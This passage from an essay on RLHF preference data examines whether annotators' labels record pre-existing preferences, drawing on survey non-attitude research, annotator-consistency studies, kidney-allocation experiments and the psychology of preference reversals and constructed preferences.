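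Researchers can't observe a preference directly, so they usually test for one by asking again in a different way. If people had the preference before they were asked, equivalent questions should reveal it, a requirement known as procedure invariance. The result shouldn't depend on which answer is on the left, or on whether people are asked to pick the better answer or the worse one. Someone still has to judge which questions are equivalent. Asking which answer is more supportive, for example, is not equivalent to asking which is more useful to someone in a hurry.

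### Thermometers and indexes

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) distinguishes reflective measures from formative ones. A reflective measure responds to something that exists independently of it, as a thermometer responds to temperature. Psychologists treat a dominance questionnaire this way when they assume that people agree with "I would make a good military leader" because they are dominant. A formative measure is an index that researchers build from its items, such as socioeconomic status calculated from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise then increases a person's status, but the increase in status does not cause the pay rise.

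A questionnaire can rank two people wrongly on dominance only if one of them really is more dominant, because there has to be "something to be wrong about", as Borsboom and colleagues put it. An index of social status can be badly designed for its purpose, but nobody can check it against a status that exists apart from income and the other items in the index.

The Bradley–Terry model has a reflective form because it assumes that each answer has a score and that the scores generate people's choices. But a good fit does not show that the scores correspond to anything in people's heads. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration by Wood, who had people toss coins and treated the results as answers to test questions. The tosses perfectly fitted the Rasch model, a standard model of ability that, like Bradley–Terry, converts the difference between two scores into a probability.

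A single annotator's label could still reflect a preference the annotator already had. A pooled reward score looks more like an index, which depends on the items it includes and their weights. In the seven-person example, removing option c put a ahead of b, although nobody had changed their mind. The temperature of a cup of tea, by contrast, does not depend on which other cups someone has measured. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the pooled score estimates something real, the average benefit of an answer to the population, only under restrictive conditions. Even as an index, a reward score can be useful for predicting which answer a new person will choose, and that prediction can be right or wrong.

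### Answers from people with no opinion

The best-known evidence that people answer questions without having opinions comes from *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse. He used a study that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

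Gradual changes of opinion don't explain why people's answers changed over two years. If they did, a person's 1958 answer should have predicted the 1960 answer better than the 1956 one did, and it was no better. Converse concluded that the public contained two main groups, one whose opinions never changed and one that answered at random. If six people in 20 belong to the first group, seven of the other 14 will land on the same side twice by luck. Thirteen people would then look consistent, and more than half of them would have been guessing.

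This two-group model almost perfectly fitted answers about whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on this question. The model fitted somewhat worse on other issues, where he supposed that a small third group had genuinely changed sides. He also considered whether the questions were badly written. People who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers about it, so the questions seemed to work for people who cared about the issue.

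*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) re-examined the same interviews and rejected the conclusion that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because a person's answers can vary over time even when the person has an attitude. Suppose that nobody guesses, but everyone leans weakly to one side and gives the answer on that side about 77% of the time. Thirteen people in 20 will again match their previous answer. If equal numbers lean each way, this population will produce exactly the same patterns of answers over three interviews as Converse's mixture, in which 30% of people have fixed opinions and 70% have no opinion and answer as if tossing a coin. It would take a fourth interview to tell the two populations apart.

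Converse's results may not carry over to preference data, because annotators compare two texts in front of them, which is in one way easier than his respondents' task of judging abstract policies.

### Repeated ratings in two alignment datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how stable annotators' judgements are by comparing the ratings that the same person gave to similar prompts. Most widely used preference datasets contain few such pairs, but two others, PRISM and PluriHarms, had enough. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. They report that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs in PRISM and 37% in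 PluriHarms.

These figures overstate the problem. The PRISM search matched prompts, not replies, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. A person who scores a good reply 90 and a poor reply to the same question 40 is not being inconsistent. PluriHarms supplied only seven distinct pairs of requests, and the researchers thought the requests in four of those pairs differed in ways that mattered. In one pair, one request asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. The 240 inconsistencies include 106 cases in which an annotator scored the request the researchers considered worse more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. Excluding these cases reduces the share of inconsistencies from 36% to 20%.

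The three remaining pairs in PluriHarms give cleaner evidence, because the two requests in each pair were judged to mean the same thing. In 71% of cases an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing its automatic shutdown. On average, annotators scored the first version 15 points higher. In another pair, about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only one point. Collecting more ratings would therefore cancel out the individual swings on the security question, but not the effect of wording on the reactor question. However, only one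 researcher judged whether the requests were equivalent, and some annotators may have thought that ignoring alarms was worse.

### The "Hello" exchange and 43 other cases

Ghafouri and colleagues also found 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored identical replies, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on separate occasions. They sorted these cases into four types: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, genuine preferences, and measurement artefacts, in which the annotator seems to have misread the reply or misunderstood the task.

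| Type of response | What the person scored | Scores | Cases of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 | 1 (2%) |

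The researchers recommend that developers discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct preferences, fix the task where it confuses people, and train on genuine preferences.

The percentages are shares of 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores conflicted, so 57% is not the rate of non-attitudes among all labels, or even among all PRISM ratings. The researchers say that such a sample cannot show how common non-attitudes are overall. They also classified the cases themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. This method made it likely that greetings and similar exchanges would be classified as non-attitudes, and all 18 were. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes.

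The three scores for the greeting cannot all record one settled opinion of it. The person may have had no opinion, used the scale differently each time, or let the rest of the conversation affect the score.

### Why filtering changes harm verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators at the median by how inconsistent they were. Removing the more inconsistent half flipped the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. If inconsistency were ordinary noise, it should have pushed scores up as often as down. The researchers infer that treating all annotators alike makes the pooled verdicts more permissive.

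However, this analysis defines inconsistency differently. The researchers compared the spread of each annotator's scores for requests on one theme, such as self-harm, with the spread of that person's scores for randomly chosen requests. They did not use repeated ratings of the same request. Annotators whose scores varied widely within themes counted as inconsistent. But a careful annotator may score a request for ways to self-harm very differently from a request for help avoiding it. An annotator who marks everything on the subject as dangerous will look more consistent and also give higher scores, which could explain part of the 13-point gap.

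A simulation with panels of five annotators supports the same conclusion. Panels from the more consistent half of the annotators reversed the whole-group panels' verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The 18.6% is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects which requests a dataset marks as harmful, but much weaker evidence that the reversed verdicts had rested on non-attitudes. The researchers have not tested whether filtering produces a better reward model.

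### Who should receive the kidney

Two studies of kidney allocation repeated the same moral questions many times. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw a few facts about each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add and the number of elderly dependants. They made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons recurred, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make participants less likely to recognise them.

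The larger of the two experiments analyzed data from 52 people. On three comparisons where almost everyone agreed, participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three that divided the group, they did so 86 to 88% of the time. Because a person's usual choice is whichever patient they picked more often, someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 presentations of a comparison would score just under 60% on average, rather than 50%.

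*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a bigger version with eight facts about each patient. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the trade-offs were harder.

Most answers therefore stayed the same. Someone who keeps choosing the same patient for two weeks, even as the layout changes, probably had some priorities before being asked. Labels for the easy comparisons in particular seem to record existing preferences, and for these a single session may be enough to learn what people think.

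The results are less reassuring for anyone who wants to learn a person's priorities in detail. An easy comparison reveals little, because people with almost any set of priorities would choose a patient who is better in nearly every respect. A close comparison shows how a person weighs dependants against years of life, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that these informative answers are also the least stable. Preference datasets for language models probably contain many close comparisons, because the competing answers often come from the same model, though an obvious mistake in one answer may make the choice easy. Two long answers to a worried parent also differ in far more ways than two short lists of facts. We can't tell from the kidney studies how stable labels for such answers are, and the participants, like most annotators, had no personal stake in the outcome.

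### Stable answers without a recorded preference

A stable answer can come from luck or habit as well as from a real preference. Converse's figures show that people who guess will sometimes repeat an answer by luck. Repeating the question more times solves that problem, but it does not rule out a fixed habit. An annotator who always chooses the longer response to save time will be perfectly consistent. Swapping the responses' positions will not expose this habit, but shortening the longer one without changing its substance might.

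An answer can also be stable under only one way of asking. In preference reversals, people choose one option but rate the other higher, and they might do so each time they are asked. Repeating just one of the questions would then suggest a settled preference, even though answers to the other contradict it.

Sometimes the preference is real but concerns something other than what the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who must pick the more "helpful" answer. One takes this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. Each annotator could give the same labels every time, so consistency checks would not reveal the different interpretations. Their disagreement with each other would look like a conflict of values even if they all thought distressed people need comfort and people with a tax question need facts.

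Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that a question does not work the same way for everyone. They look for it by asking people how they understood the question, or by testing whether groups with similar overall views answer a particular item differently. If annotators disagree about values, a developer might build personalised reward models, but if they disagree about what "helpful" means, the developer should rewrite the question, perhaps by asking separately whether each answer is accurate, complete and clear. Asking annotators for their reasons could help distinguish these cases, although people in choice-blindness experiments sometimes give reasons for choices they did not make.

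### Unstable answers from people with preferences

An unstable answer also doesn't show that a person has no preference. A person may regard two patients as equally deserving and pick one at random each time. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's priorities from all their choices and found that answers changed most when the two patients scored nearly the same on those priorities. They note that a person who picks at random in such cases could still have a stable way of deciding. That person's labels would mislead only if a developer treated a single choice as a firm preference.

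People also change their minds for good reasons. An annotator who approves a confident medical answer and then learns that it is false should label it differently next time. Making repeated choices can teach people what matters to them. Keswani and colleagues looked for such patterns by fitting a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They then split participants at the median on two measures: how often they repeated their answers, and how closely their models agreed between sessions. "Unstable" here means only less stable than the typical participant.

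People who repeated their answers more often tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out which facts mattered most to them, in which case a developer should favour their later choices, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, which would be a reason to favour the earlier ones. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures kept using many facts and changed the weight they gave them. When AI models were trained on each person's own choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 people who were stable on both measures. Another 55 people gave unstable answers even though their models changed little, which could happen if their priorities were steady but left some comparisons nearly tied. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot separate legitimate changes of mind from fatigue or noise using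 choices alone, so they also need to ask people why they chose as they did.

Inattention probably explains some unstable answers, such as the score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the question, but it does not fit the kidney results well. Boerstler and colleagues discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check. In the larger experiment, a window also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Careless clicking should be quick, but participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice on a divisive comparison. For one comparison, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

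A statistician might respond that none of this requires a theory of non-attitudes, because a richer noise model could estimate each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty and weight the labels accordingly. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, and that if an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. But they object that a general noise term treats an answer with no preference behind it like an answer that is informative for one particular wording. A model could in principle separate the two, but only with data in which the same people answer the same question repeatedly and in different wordings, because a single label per person doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

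### Auditing the state of annotators

Even an annotator with stable priorities might judge differently after a hard shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people who work under sustained strain, or spend long periods with distressing material, may come to favour replies that immediately comfort and validate over ones that move on to advice. Their labels would then reflect a preference they had at the time, but perhaps not one they would have after a rest.

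A calculation in the paper shows why such an effect might not average out. Suppose two replies are evenly matched, 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the more comforting reply by 15 percentage points. The comforting reply then wins 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would only make the 53% estimate more precise. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels would score the comforting reply about 0.12 higher, a difference that reinforcement learning can amplify. With the penalty constant $\beta$ set to 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the comforting reply by $e^{0.12/0.1}$, or about 3.3.

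Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 annotators work in teams of 200 and their judgements have a correlation of 0.1 within each team, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference annotators, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

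The proposed audit would check whether labels drift during a work session or as distressing prompts become more frequent, and whether many annotators' labels shift together after a change in instructions. Drift that remained after accounting for the topic, model version and instructions would support the hypothesis, while steady labels would weaken it. Outsiders can rarely run these checks, because the checks require knowing who gave each label and what that person had seen before. The paper therefore also includes a plan for a pilot comparing how three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, respond to 200 prompts, some of them about grief or loneliness. The pilot could show whether the paper's measures of comforting language are reliable, but not whether strained annotators caused that language. OpenAI's GPT-4o, not human annotators, rated the new comparisons used to train Tulu 3 8B.

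A developer could learn more by showing annotators some pairs twice, early and late in a shift. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

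## The theory that preferences are constructed when people are asked

Repeated labels can't show whether an annotator would have ranked two answers the same way if asked to score them instead of choosing between them. Psychologists have studied this problem since the late 1960s, mostly with gambles, consumer goods and public policies. They found that equivalent ways of asking often produce different rankings, and many came to think that people construct their preferences while they answer.

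Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), introduces the idea with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing" until he calls them. According to the theory, people who face a complex or unfamiliar choice are often like the third umpire, because they have no preference until they are asked for one.

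### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They designed pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff, such as these two:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | $3.95 |
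| Long shot | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Nobody played the bets. The students picked the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they then asked a higher price for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did so for every pair in which they had picked the safe bet. When students had picked the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6% of the time.

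*The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006) explains that these answers violate procedure invariance, which models of rational choice assume. A seller's lowest price for a bet is the sum she values exactly as much as the bet. If she would rather play the safe bet, and she prefers more money to less, she should ask more for it. In Slovic's comparison, a pan balance weighs two objects against each other and a sliding scale weighs them one at a time, but both find the same object heavier. The bets, however, change order when people price them instead of choosing between them.

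Random errors alone cannot produce this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student ranked the bets the same way in both tasks but sometimes misreported the ranking. No error rates in the model would reproduce their figures. In the closest workable version, the two kinds of reversal are equally common, but in the data one made up 42.5% of all responses and the other 3.1%. The students weren't indifferent either. On a four-point scale, they rated the strength of their preference for the safe bet at 3.10 on average when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they didn't. Randomness may still contribute, and Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by combining the effect of the response format with random variation in choice.

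Reversals can also be repeatable. In a later experiment, 14 students played the bets for money, and made each choice and set each price three times. One of them, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. He priced the near-certain bet at 400 points each time and the other at 500, 650 and 550, so he always put a higher price on the bet he didn't choose.

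### Economists try to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible flaws that would make preference reversals irrelevant to economic theory. For example, participants might not have cared about imaginary money, might have named high selling prices out of a habit of bargaining, or might have behaved oddly because psychologists were running the study. The reversals persisted when Grether and Plott added incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and ran the sessions themselves.

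Slovic recounts stronger attempts by other economists to reduce the reversals. One team raised the stakes and gave one bet in each pair a higher average payoff. Another researcher put the money on a desk in front of the participants and saw somewhat fewer reversals, but still a substantial number. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino had already shown the same pattern in their choices and prices. Of those who chose the safe bet in one typical pair, 87% put a higher selling price on the long shot.

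Tversky and colleagues then tested whether the inconsistency arose because people's preferences were circular or because people valued a bet differently when pricing it than when choosing. They asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash, and analysed cases where the cash fell between the two prices they had named. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $3.80. If she then takes $5 in cash over the long shot, she has asked $6 for something she would give up for $5. Such overpricing accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals, and circular preferences for only 10%. This means only that people's prices were too high compared with their choices, and doesn't establish that the choices express their true preferences.

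### How the question can shape the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the high prices to the way people set them. A price is an amount of money, so someone pricing the long shot starts with the $16 she could win and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss. Because the adjustment is crude, the price stays too close to the prize. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare the odds side by side. One student told the interviewer that his assessment of the long shot changed when he saw it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something".

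An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this explanation. The ratio between the two prizes predicted which bet people would pay more for (correlation 0.55) but was unrelated to which one they chose. The difference between the possible losses predicted their choices (correlation 0.82) but not their prices. If people had worked out one overall value for each bet and reported it in both tasks, prizes and losses should have affected both prices and choices.

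Slovic and colleagues later proposed a more general hypothesis, called scale compatibility, that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as their answer. They tested it by replacing cash prizes with non-cash prizes, such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas. The prizes were then no longer in the same units as a price in dollars, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Matching units therefore seem to cause some of the reversals, but not all.

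Choosing has its own bias, called the prominence effect. People tend to choose the option that is better on the most important attribute, partly because that gives them a reason they can easily defend. Slovic reports a study by Irwin and colleagues in which 41% of respondents chose cleaner air over an upgraded computer but put a higher price on the computer. He suggests that choosing makes people think of noble reasons for preferring clean air, while naming a price makes them think of what computers cost. This example is closer to preference data than the bets are, because it involves something people might call a value.

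People usually demand more money to part with an object than they would pay to acquire it. Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed, attributes this gap to the order in which considerations come to mind. According to the theory, both buyers and sellers ask themselves what is good about having the object and what is good about having the money, but sellers start with the object and buyers start with the money. The first question gets a fuller answer because attention declines and the first set of thoughts interferes with recall of the second. When the researchers asked people to list their thoughts, sellers produced thoughts favourable to the object earlier than buyers did. When people were told to consider the questions in the opposite order, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank or disappeared.

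Political scientists reached a similar account from surveys. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, start from interviews in which Americans answered the same questions six months apart. On relations with Russia and on the level of government services, only 45 to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% could have done so by chance. Converse had attributed such instability to people who had no opinions, while his critics attributed it to imprecise measurement of largely stable attitudes. Zaller and Feldman propose instead that most people hold conflicting considerations, or reasons for favouring one side of an issue. In their account, people asked a question recall a sample of these reasons and base their answer on it. Reasons that the questionnaire or recent events have brought to mind are overrepresented in the sample.

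One example is Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought that most rich people didn't deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at welfare recipients who refused to work. He couldn't decide how much weight to give to productivity, so his answer depended on which thought was foremost in his mind.

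This could affect a label. Suppose an annotator has six considerations about two answers to a political question, four favouring A and two favouring B. She recalls three at random and sides with the majority of them, so she will pick A 80% of the time. Now suppose the instructions always remind her of one of the considerations favouring B, and she recalls two of the other five at random. She will pick A only 60% of the time, although her considerations haven't changed. A Bradley–Terry model would put A's score 1.4 above B's in the first case and 0.4 above it in the second.

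Earlier questions in a survey can change the answers to later ones. During the Cold War, 37% of Americans in one half of a split sample said that communist reporters should be allowed to work in the United States. The other half were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed in Russia, which most favoured, and 73% then said they would admit the Russians. Presumably the first question made people think about fairness. Neither percentage is obviously the correct measure of what the public thought, but comparing the two shows that many people cared about treating both countries equally once they thought of it.

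### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found that preferences people construct when asked can still be consistent with one another. In one experiment, students said whether they would buy each of several products, such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories, for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each. Students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest offered about $16. Yet almost everyone in both groups would pay more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

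An observer who saw only one student's prices would find a sensible ranking with sensible gaps, and could fit a utility function to it. Ariely and colleagues call this an "illusion of order", because the prices look as if they came from stable underlying preferences. MIT Media Lab's related project description, *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics*, says that a person's first decision "imprints" a previously malleable preference and later decisions stay in line with it. If that is right, an annotator who happens to score the first answer of the day at 70 may score the rest consistently around it. Ghafouri and colleagues list coherence with related attitudes among the signs of a genuine preference, but coherence alone can't distinguish a genuine preference from a constructed one. Their other tests, such as rewording the question, are more likely to distinguish them because they vary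 what might have shaped the answer.

The size of the anchoring effect is uncertain. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak anchoring when they repeated the test with ordinary goods in 2012. The original experiment is also limited evidence that preferences are constructed, because the anchor changed what people would pay but didn't make them prefer the worse wine. They seem to have already had a real ranking and constructed only the amounts. The result is therefore more worrying for ratings on a 100-point scale than for choices between two answers, which RLHF uses more.

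Sometimes people don't know whether they like something. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec use the story of Tom persuading his friends that painting a fence was a treat as a model for ordinary consumers. They asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them $2. When both groups learned that the reading was free, the students who had been asked about paying were more willing to attend. In other cases, people had no settled view of whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it.

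### The argument from varying answers

These findings support an argument against reading preference data as a record. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People's answers depend on the method of asking, even when the methods are equivalent.
2. No method has a better claim than the others to reveal what people preferred beforehand.
3. Therefore the answers do not record preferences that people already had.

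The conclusion doesn't follow directly. If two clocks show different times and nobody knows which to trust, there is still a correct time, and one of the clocks may be showing it. Similarly, a student could have preferred the safe bet all along and recorded that preference when choosing, even if an observer couldn't tell. A defender of the argument can reply that if the response scale, the order of recall and the considerations that come to mind are enough to explain both the choice and the price, a hidden ranking adds nothing to the explanation, and there is little reason to believe in it. This is an inference to the best explanation, and its strength depends on how fully those mechanisms account for the choice and the price.

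The first premise also covers fewer cases than it seems to. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave the two bets in each pair nearly equal average payoffs, because the method of asking can affect the answer when options are close. No one is likely to choose a sure $4 over a sure $2 and then charge more for the $2. Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, surgical treatments and environmental policies. People who have eaten the same breakfast for twenty years already know whether they like it before a survey asks.

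Values can be well practised too. A vegetarian who has turned down meat at hundreds of dinners had that preference before anyone asked about it, and a believer may have defended a religious teaching for decades. Zaller later acknowledged that a fuller version of his theory overlooks attitudes that are harder to shape. But someone with a well-practised value may still have no practised view on a particular comparison, such as which of two chatbot replies better explains vegetarianism to a sceptical relative.

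### Do people discover their preferences?

In 1996, Plott himself proposed a way to resist the second premise. His discovered preference hypothesis says that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. On this view, people's first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive and full of mistakes. Their answers after many rounds are better evidence of their preferences because they come closer to what they wanted all along.

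Markets provide the main evidence. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether compared market and non-market tasks and observed reversals in the first round of a second-price auction, where the winner trades at the runner-up's bid. According to Slovic, they and another pair of researchers eventually eliminated reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

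Reversals could disappear because people discover their preferences or because they are trained to be consistent. People who lose money whenever their prices contradict their choices have a reason to make the two agree, whether or not they had a preference to begin with. In 2003, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden proposed another explanation, which they called shaping, in which bidders in repeated auctions may adjust their valuations towards the prices they saw in earlier rounds. Bidders would then become consistent, but different early prices would have led them to different valuations. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues, the influence of an arbitrary anchor did not fade as people gained experience of a good, and market forces did not necessarily reduce it. These results fit shaping better than Plott's explanation that people discover their preferences.

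Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis gives little reason to treat labels as records of people's values, because annotation lacks the conditions under which he expects people to discover their preferences. An annotator who picks a script for a nervous parent never finds out how the conversation with the child went. She may learn whether she agreed with other annotators or followed the instructions, but that feedback would teach her to predict the developer's preference rather than discover her own.

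### Correcting choices for error

Another response is to accept that raw choices are unreliable and try to correct them. Several behavioural economists propose to work out what a person would choose with full information, unlimited attention and no lapses of self-control, and to treat that as the person's real preference. For the bets, this might mean keeping the choices and discarding the prices, on the grounds that people fixate on the prize when they name a price.

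Lichtenstein and Slovic came close to testing the idea when they interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. The interviewer described a money pump to the other five. One student, for example, preferred the near-certain bet but had priced it at 400 points on his last try and the long shot at 550. The interviewer could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the near-certain bet, and then buy that back for 400. The student would be 150 points poorer and own nothing new, and the interviewer could start again. Three more students changed their answers after hearing this. The last two refused and insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

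Some of these corrections look like repairs. One student defended a price by saying it was less than half the prize. When the interviewer reminded him that his chance of winning was far below one half, he admitted that he hadn't been thinking of the odds. He had made a mistake by his own standards, so correcting it would help him express what he wanted. Another student, however, explained that he used "two different models" for choosing bets and pricing them, thought both were sound enough, and wouldn't change them. It's not clear what error a purifier should remove from his answers, or which answer would remain.

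Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden turned this difficulty into a general objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that preference purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. The economist's task is then to see through the distortion. They object that nobody has explained what psychological process would give the inner agent consistent preferences. A cafeteria customer might take the cake when it's at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, attention and powers of reasoning, he might still want cake more when he sees it first. He would have made no error of logic or fact, because reasoning can correct his beliefs about calories but doesn't determine how strongly he should want cake.

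The objection allows correcting mistakes that people recognise as mistakes, but not assuming in advance that one consistent ranking will remain once all the mistakes are gone. Purification would need that assumption to defend the view that preference data record people's values.

Alignment researchers face the same problem in a mathematical form. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes their usual model of human choice, in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its expected utility. With two options, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula. The model allows only for random mistakes, but preference reversals are systematic. Programmers could add a list of known biases, but they would miss any that psychologists haven't found. In 2019, Shah and colleagues proposed having the AI system learn people's biases and preferences together, but behaviour alone isn't enough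 to tell the two apart. Someone who always picks B may like B and choose well, or may dislike B and choose as badly as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out such absurd alternatives. An AI system can therefore separate people's preferences from their errors only if someone first decides what counts as an error.

### Building preferences out of values

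*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al.) agrees that people construct preferences, but says that they construct them from reasons and values. Many of the concepts involved, such as "patronising", "cruel" and "generous", both describe and evaluate. An annotator comparing two replies to a grieving user might notice that one is patronising and the other is blunt. She has to decide how much each fault matters here before she has a preference. She forms her ranking during the task, drawing on a concern for the user's dignity that she already had.

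On this view, as in the evidence account described earlier, a choice is evidence of a person's values but not a copy of them. This helps explain the study of clean air and computers. People who chose the clean air but put a higher price on the better computer valued both and had no fixed rate of exchange between them. They needn't have been confused about what they cared about. Someone who saw only their choices would overestimate how far they would sacrifice the computer for clean air, and someone who saw only their prices would overestimate how far they would sacrifice clean air for the computer. Sartori likewise seems to have had steady concerns about injustice and shirking but no settled way of weighing them.

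There may be no correct weighting for an analyst to find. David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggested in 1991 that people have many goals that they cannot measure on one scale, and so have no single quantity to maximise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accordingly recommend that AI systems learn how people apply evaluative concepts, and model how people trade values off and when they decline to. Such a system would treat "patronising" as an input to the annotator's decision and try to predict how her ranking would change with the question, whereas a standard reward model learns only a score for the reply.

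This is the most plausible reading of the evidence so far, since it explains why answers shift with the method but rarely become random. It assumes that values are steadier than the preferences people build from them, which is probably true for a vegetarian or a devout parent but doubtful for the students who couldn't tell whether a poetry reading was a pleasure or a chore. Asking people directly for their values doesn't avoid the problem, because a question about values also has its own wording and scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad review and a research agenda, and don't claim to have settled the matter.

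### Archaeologists and architects

In 1993, Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic applied the theory to contingent valuation, a method in which economists ask people what they would pay for an environmental benefit, such as protecting a wetland, that few of them have ever priced. Gregory and colleagues argued that if questioning helps to create preferences, survey designers should work as architects, who build "a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

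They recommended multi-attribute utility theory. The analyst helps people break the decision into attributes, judge each option on each attribute, decide how much each one matters, and combine the results, rather than asking them for a single figure. For the two replies to the parent, an annotator might separately judge warmth, accuracy, respect for the family's faith and ease of use in a real conversation. She would then set the weights, look at the resulting ranking, and revise the weights if the ranking seemed wrong. This takes far longer than clicking on the better reply, and it gives the analyst new influence, because an attribute missing from the list gets no weight.

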